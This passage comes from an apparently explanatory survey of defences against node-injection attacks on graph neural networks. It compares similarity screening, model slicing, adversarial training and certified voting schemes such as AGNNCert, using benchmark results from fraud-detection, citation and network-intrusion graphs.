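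3. For each selected account, run every slice and find the first layer whose output has changed. In a model that takes a plain mean, the nearest responsible account is that many hops away. In a GCN, it may be one hop further.
4. Remove the edges of the new accounts at that distance and run the model again. If the old label returns, ask staff to check those accounts.

Step 4 contributes most to exposing injected nodes, and it doesn't require slices. A defender could remove each recent account in turn and rerun the full model. Slices would save time by narrowing the search, but perhaps not much on a dense graph. The average review in YelpChi has about 167 neighbours, so a very large number of reviews may be two hops away.

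Removing accounts one at a time can also miss a group of injected accounts. In the one-layer example, four injected accounts with scores of −1 lower the target's mean to −0.25. Removing any one of them raises the mean only to −0.14, so the label stays "real" and each account looks harmless. The defender would have to test sets of accounts, as SliceGX does, and the number of possible sets grows very quickly with the number of accounts.

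The harder problem is that genuine nodes can also influence predictions. For example, a new review from an honest customer may change an account's label, and the change may be correct. Staff could use a slice check to choose which accounts to investigate, but they would need other evidence, such as proof of purchase, to decide which ones are fake.

### What would a fair test measure?

The main question is how many of the injected nodes that pass the screen the slice check would catch. This can't be worked out from their separate detection rates. If the screen catches 50% of injected nodes and the slice check catches 60%, together they could catch anywhere from 60% to 100%, depending on how many nodes both catch. A test should therefore compare the same model with no defence, the screen alone, the slice check alone, and both.

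The attacks tested should include G-NIA, which injects a single node with a single edge and so leaves little to detect, and attacks that can pass a screen, such as QUGIA or TDGIA with HAO. The researchers should report results separately for injected nodes attached directly to the target and those further away, since the hop-distance argument implies different results for each. At least one graph should contain real fraud. The researchers should also add legitimate new nodes with about as many edges as the injected ones, because otherwise a detector that flags every influential new node would appear to work very well.

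Thresholds should be set on clean data alone, so that every method has the same false alarm rate, perhaps 1%. The test should report the share of injected nodes caught, the accuracy recovered on their targets, the accuracy lost on clean graphs, and the time per prediction. It should also include simpler detectors. Xu and colleagues' DETECTA looks for victims with divided neighbourhoods, and *Detection and Defense of Topological Adversarial Attacks on Graphs* proposes an even simpler threshold test for single nodes. A baseline that removes recent accounts without using slices would show whether slicing adds anything.

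Finally, the test needs to include an attacker who knows about the slice check. Unlike NNSlicer's slices, an l-sliced GNN is a shorter neural network, so an attacker with a surrogate model can calculate gradients through every slice. The attack could then penalize disagreement between layers, much as HAO penalizes low similarity. It could also attach its nodes directly to the target, where the slices may agree even without the penalty.

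## How do screening and slicing compare with adversarial training and certified defences?

Similarity screens change the graph and slicing inspects the model, whereas adversarial training changes how the model learns. The defender repeatedly attacks the model during training and adjusts its weights so that the model still gives the correct labels on the attacked graph. These attacks can include injected nodes. A certified defence comes with a proof that no attack within a stated budget can change a given prediction.

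### A common test for injection attacks

Zheng, Zou and colleagues (2021), in *Graph Robustness Benchmark*, tried to make published results comparable with a shared set of graphs, attacks and defences. Their rules for injection are:

- The defender trains on trusted data that doesn't include the test nodes. In the 2020 KDD Cup, the training graph did include them, so a defender could memorise every genuine node and treat any other node as injected.
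- The attacker injects nodes only after training. They have the graph and its features, but not the test labels, the model or any details of the defence. They may query the model a limited number of times.
- The number of injected nodes, the edges per node and the feature values all have caps.
- Every attack runs against every defence. A defence's score is a weighted average of its accuracies, in which the i-th worst result gets a weight proportional to 1/i². With five attacks and one clean run, the worst result makes up about two-thirds of the score.

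The table shows part of the ranking for the largest graph, grb-aminer, which has 659,574 papers. Accuracy is in percent. The low-degree targets are a third of the test nodes, drawn from those with the fewest neighbours after leaving out the bottom 5%.

| Rank | Model | No attack | TDGIA, all targets | TDGIA, low-degree targets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | GAT with adversarial training | 67.93 | 67.69 | 59.54 |
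| 2 | RobustGCN with adversarial training | 65.76 | 63.62 | 56.83 |
| 3 | Simplified GCN with layer normalisation | 66.68 | 62.20 | 56.73 |
| 4 | RobustGCN | 65.85 | 61.99 | 56.12 |
| 5 | GCN with layer normalisation | 66.20 | 60.38 | 53.51 |
| 10 | GAT | 68.02 | 56.63 | 42.40 |

Adversarial training cut GAT's loss under TDGIA from 11.4 points to 0.2 and barely reduced its performance on clean data. Most of the gain came from low-degree targets, since even the ordinary GAT lost less than one point on high-degree targets. The benefit varied between models. TAGCN, another type of GNN, ranked ninth with adversarial training and eighth with layer normalisation.

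The grb-aminer ranking includes no similarity screen, because GNNGuard needed too much memory for the larger graphs and its faster version, EGNNGuard, came later. Zheng and colleagues conclude that layer normalisation and adversarial training outperform earlier purpose-built defences, but the ranking doesn't show how a more efficient screen would have performed.

### Larger attacks

Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Emergent Robustness Degradation While Scaling Graph Learning*, used the same graphs but injected up to five times as many nodes. Once the attacker had added more than 300 nodes to the benchmark's version of Cora, about 11% of the graph, the error rates of many models rose by more than 50%. The attack was FGSM, a simple gradient method that doesn't disguise its nodes. These are the accuracies in percent:

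| Model | Cora, clean | Cora, smallest attack | Cora, largest attack | Aminer, clean | Aminer, largest attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | 84.2 | 65.6 | 12.4 | 63.4 | 24.5 |
| GCN with adversarial training | 83.5 | 82.5 | 35.6 | 64.1 | 32.4 |
| GAT with adversarial training | 79.6 | 79.4 | 79.3 | 63.9 | 61.1 |
| GATGuard (GNNGuard with a GAT) | 81.7 | 80.6 | 79.4 | out of memory | out of memory |
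| DRAGON | 84.1 | 84.2 | 83.3 | 64.3 | 49.7 |

On Cora, a GCN with adversarial training looked safe against the smallest attack but lost more than half its accuracy against the largest. Accuracy with screening barely changed. Screening compares connected nodes by similarity, so if it can cut the edges of one dissimilar node, it can usually cut those of a thousand. By the same reasoning, extra nodes would probably do a lot of harm once they can pass the screen, as nodes made with HAO can.

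DRAGON is Yuan and colleagues' own defence. It learns to predict hidden edges in a clean graph, then removes edges from the attacked graph that don't fit what it learned. It also adds random noise to each layer's representations to mask changes caused by injected nodes. Its results are hard to interpret. Its accuracy under the largest attack on Aminer is 49.7% in one table and 39.7% in another. In the test of DRAGON's components on Cora, the underlying GAT kept 75.2% accuracy without any of them, whereas an ordinary GAT in the main results fell to 14.3%, so it is unclear how much of the protection on Cora comes from DRAGON itself.

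### Where adversarial training can go wrong

An attack may change a node's surroundings so much that its old label no longer fits. Adversarial training still pushes the model towards that label, so the model may learn a false rule. Li, Chen and colleagues (2024) make this argument about attacks that change edges in *Boosting the Adversarial Robustness of Graph Neural Networks*, and it seems to apply to injection too. Suppose the review site trains on graphs in which each real customer has acquired 20 fake neighbours but is still labelled "real". The model may learn that fake neighbours don't matter, which would make it worse at finding fraud.

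Their alternative, GOOD-AT, screens edges with small classifiers trained on simulated attacks. Each classifier learns from a different attacked graph to tell added edges from original ones, and GOOD-AT cuts any edge that at least one classifier flags. With 20 classifiers, accuracy on Cora fell from 85.3% on clean data to 76.8% when the attacker changed 15% of the edges. Li, Chen and colleagues also attacked GOOD-AT with full knowledge of its classifiers. Edges that avoided detection did much less damage, even to an ordinary GCN. They suggest this trade-off is general but haven't proved it, and they didn't test injected nodes. HAO also weakens attacks on an ordinary GCN, yet it leaves them strong enough to defeat GNNGuard.

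The clearest evidence against adversarial training as a defence against node injection comes from SEGIA, the single-edge attack. With a very large budget, it defeated models trained with FLAG. But FLAG trains models only on altered features, so a model trained on injected nodes might do better.

A newer form of adversarial training has no results on injection. In *A Separation Principle for Adversarial Attacks and Defense of Graph Neural Networks*, Mafi, Jafarpour and Pirani (2026) study changes to existing nodes' features and prove that, for a linear GCN, the most damaging change is the product of two independent parts. The graph determines the size of the change at each node, which is proportional to the square root of the node's degree, and the model's weights determine the direction. Training against this change raised worst-case accuracy from 16.0% to 41.3% on Cora, but only from 40.6%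 to 42.6% on Pubmed.

### New devices on a monitored network

Galli, Venturi and colleagues (2025), in *Defending Network Intrusion Detection Systems Based on Graph Neural Networks*, tested adversarial training against a more realistic attacker. In their graphs, nodes are network addresses and edges are recorded connections, and the GNN labels each connection as benign or malicious. The attacker has taken over a machine inside a company and wants to hide its malicious traffic, but can't read the model's predictions or set features directly. To add a node, the attacker has to contact an outside device that is new to the network or take over another machine inside it.

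The model first trains on clean data for 100 rounds. For the next 100, the defender adds copies of benign connections, keeping features such as duration and size but moving both ends to addresses with very few connections. The number of copies rises every 20 rounds.

The data cover five botnets from the CTU-13 dataset and eight kinds of attack from the TON-IoT dataset, with ten benign connections for each malicious one. Adding nodes was the least effective attack. Even without the extra training, detection suffered only when the attacker added more than 100 nodes to test graphs of about 3,400 to 168,000 nodes. The added nodes carried ordinary benign traffic, whereas attacks such as TDGIA optimise every feature, so injection may be weaker in practice than citation benchmarks suggest.

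Adding benign connections from compromised machines did much more damage. For one botnet, Menti, the average detection rate under this attack was 2.7% for the original model and 92.6% for the hardened one. This gain doesn't carry over to injected nodes, and the training never adds a new address. Galli and colleagues show the results for injected nodes only as curves. On clean data, the training slightly raised the average F1 score, from 0.959 to 0.962 on CTU-13 and from 0.994 to 0.995 on TON-IoT. None of the attacks was designed to defeat the hardened model.

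### Certifying a prediction by vote

Li and Wang (2025), in *AGNNCert*, obtain a guarantee by dividing the graph and taking a vote:

1. Use a hash function, which turns a name into a fixed but arbitrary-looking number, to distribute the edges among T subgraphs. Every subgraph keeps all the nodes and their features.
2. Run the GNN on each subgraph and count its label for the target as one vote. The label with the most votes wins. In a tie, the class with the lower number wins.
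3. Calculate how many votes an attacker could change without changing the result:

**M = ⌊(c₁ − c₂ − t)/2⌋**

Here c₁ and c₂ are the numbers of votes for the winner and the runner-up. The brackets mean rounding down, and t is 1 if the winner has the higher class number and 0 otherwise.

Suppose the review site uses 30 subgraphs, and account 4 gets 21 votes for "fake" and 9 for "real". If "real" is class 1 and "fake" is class 2, then t = 1 and M = ⌊11/2⌋ = 5. After five changed votes, "fake" still wins 16 to 14. After six, the vote is 15 to 15 and the tie goes to "real". If the class numbers were swapped, the tie would go to "fake", so M would be 6.

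The number of votes an injected node can change depends on how the defender divides the graph. One method assigns each edge to a subgraph by hashing the names of the two nodes it connects. An injected account can affect a subgraph only if at least one of its edges is there, so an account with three edges can change up to three votes. An account with six edges could change six votes, more than the example allows. On the review site, a single review of a popular product might create hundreds of edges.

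The other method divides the graph by node. It replaces each edge with two one-way edges and assigns each of these by its sender alone:

**subgraph of u → v = hash(u) mod T + 1**

All of an account's outgoing edges are then in the same subgraph. In the others, the account can receive messages but not send any, so it can't influence the target. It can therefore change only one vote, however many edges it has. In the example, no five injected accounts could change the label "fake".

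The guarantee holds even if the attacker knows everything about the model and the defence. It is consistent with Zou and colleagues' lemma, which sets no limit on the number of injected nodes. However, dividing by node is safe only if the weight of a message doesn't depend on how many other nodes its sender sends messages to. Li and Wang write the GCN as a plain mean, which meets this condition. A GCN with weights of 1/√(dᵢdⱼ) may not meet it if the degrees count outgoing edges.

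### What the certificates are worth

Certified accuracy at m is the share of test nodes that get the correct label and have an M of at least m. Li and Wang report that dividing by node gives a certified accuracy of about 70% for 200 injected nodes, each with any number of edges.

A certificate for 200 nodes is less impressive than it sounds. It needs at least 400 subgraphs, because even a unanimous vote across T subgraphs certifies at most T/2 changes. A Pubmed paper with five neighbours receives messages in at most five of those subgraphs. In the other 395 or more, the model classifies the paper from its own features alone, and these votes are all identical because AGNNCert uses the same model for every subgraph.

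The identical votes therefore form a majority whenever a target has fewer than T/2 neighbours, and the final label is the one the model would give without any edges. In the 21–9 example, suppose account 4 has 12 neighbours, each assigned to a different subgraph. The other 18 subgraphs all vote "fake", so the neighbours can't change the result.

The natural comparison is therefore with a network that ignores edges, because injected nodes can't change its predictions, but Li and Wang compare AGNNCert only with other certified defences. On Citeseer, AGNNCert's accuracy on clean data was 65% to 67%, while an edge-free network in Chen and colleagues' experiments reached 65.6% with different training data. YelpChi would be a better test, because its graph is much denser. Relying on a target's own features is also risky when fraudsters write their own profiles. The proof doesn't cover changes to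 the target's features, since these appear in every subgraph.

The table shows the cost of AGNNCert with a GCN. Times are for predicting and certifying the test nodes.

| Dataset | GCN accuracy | Divided by edge | Divided by node | GCN time | Time, divided by node |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora-ML | 73% | 70% | 68% | 0.01 s | 7.5 s |
| Citeseer | 66% | 65% | 67% | 0.01 s | 8.4 s |
| Pubmed | 86% | 81% | 82% | 0.02 s | 42.7 s |
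| Amazon Computers | 81% | 76% | 76% | 0.08 s | 36.4 s |

AGNNCert reduced accuracy from 72% to 68% on a network of 2.4 million Amazon products, and with 80 subgraphs it raised prediction time from 1.1 to 107 seconds. An older certified defence, Bi-RS, is much slower. It runs the model on 50,000 randomly altered graphs, which took almost 17 hours on Pubmed, and its guarantee has a 1% chance of being wrong. When each injected node had five edges, AGNNCert certified clearly more predictions than Bi-RS if it divided the graph by node, and about as many if it divided the graph by edge.

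### Certificates for poisoned training data

AGNNCert assumes that the model is clean. *Deterministic Certification of Graph Neural Networks against Graph Poisoning Attacks* (Li, Pang and colleagues, 2025) introduced PGNNCert, which deals with nodes injected before training. PGNNCert divides the training graph in the same way as AGNNCert but trains a separate model on each subgraph. When the defender divides by node, an injected node can alter only one model, and so only one vote. If the node is still there at prediction time, the same hash puts it in the same subgraph, so it still affects only that vote. The proof assumes that the attacker can't add labelled training nodes.

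With 60 subgraphs on Cora-ML, certified accuracy was 58.8% for 25 injected nodes, compared with 67.5% accuracy on clean data. A certificate for 25 nodes requires a margin of at least 50 votes, such as 55 to 5. Actual attacks may do less damage than the certificate allows for. When Metattack made 40 changes, accuracy was still 66.1%, although Metattack doesn't inject nodes. In the main tests, a GCN divided by node lost five points of clean accuracy on Cora-ML, one on Pubmed and none on Amazon Computers. Using N subgraphs can make training and prediction take about N times as long, but the models can train in parallel.

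### Comparing the four approaches

The figures below come from different experiments, so they don't rank the approaches against one another.

| | Similarity screening | Model slicing | Adversarial training | Certified voting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **What it assumes** | Injected nodes are unlike their neighbours | Attacks leave unusual traces inside the model | Real attacks resemble the practice attacks | The attack stays within the certified budget |
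| **Retraining** | Not for a simple filter, but GNNGuard trains with its screen in place | Not for the model, but a detector needs reference slices or its own training | Yes | Recommended for AGNNCert; PGNNCert trains one model per subgraph |
| **Evidence on injected nodes** | GNNGuard kept 83% accuracy on Cora against attacks that ignore similarity | None | GAT lost 0.2 points to TDGIA on grb-aminer | Proof, with 58.8% certified accuracy for 25 nodes on Cora-ML |
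| **Evidence under adaptive attack** | HAO cut GNNGuard to 40–51% on Cora | None for GNNs; attackers have defeated similar image detectors | Little; SEGIA defeated FLAG without being designed for it | Holds for every attack within the budget |
| **Cost** | 1.4 points of clean accuracy on Cora, at least 6.5 on Squirrel; little extra time if it compares only linked nodes | 4 seconds to 9 minutes per image with NNSlicer | Slower training; 0.1 points of clean accuracy for GAT on grb-aminer, 4 on Cora | Up to 5 points of clean accuracy with a GCN; about 100 times the prediction time on 2.4 million products |
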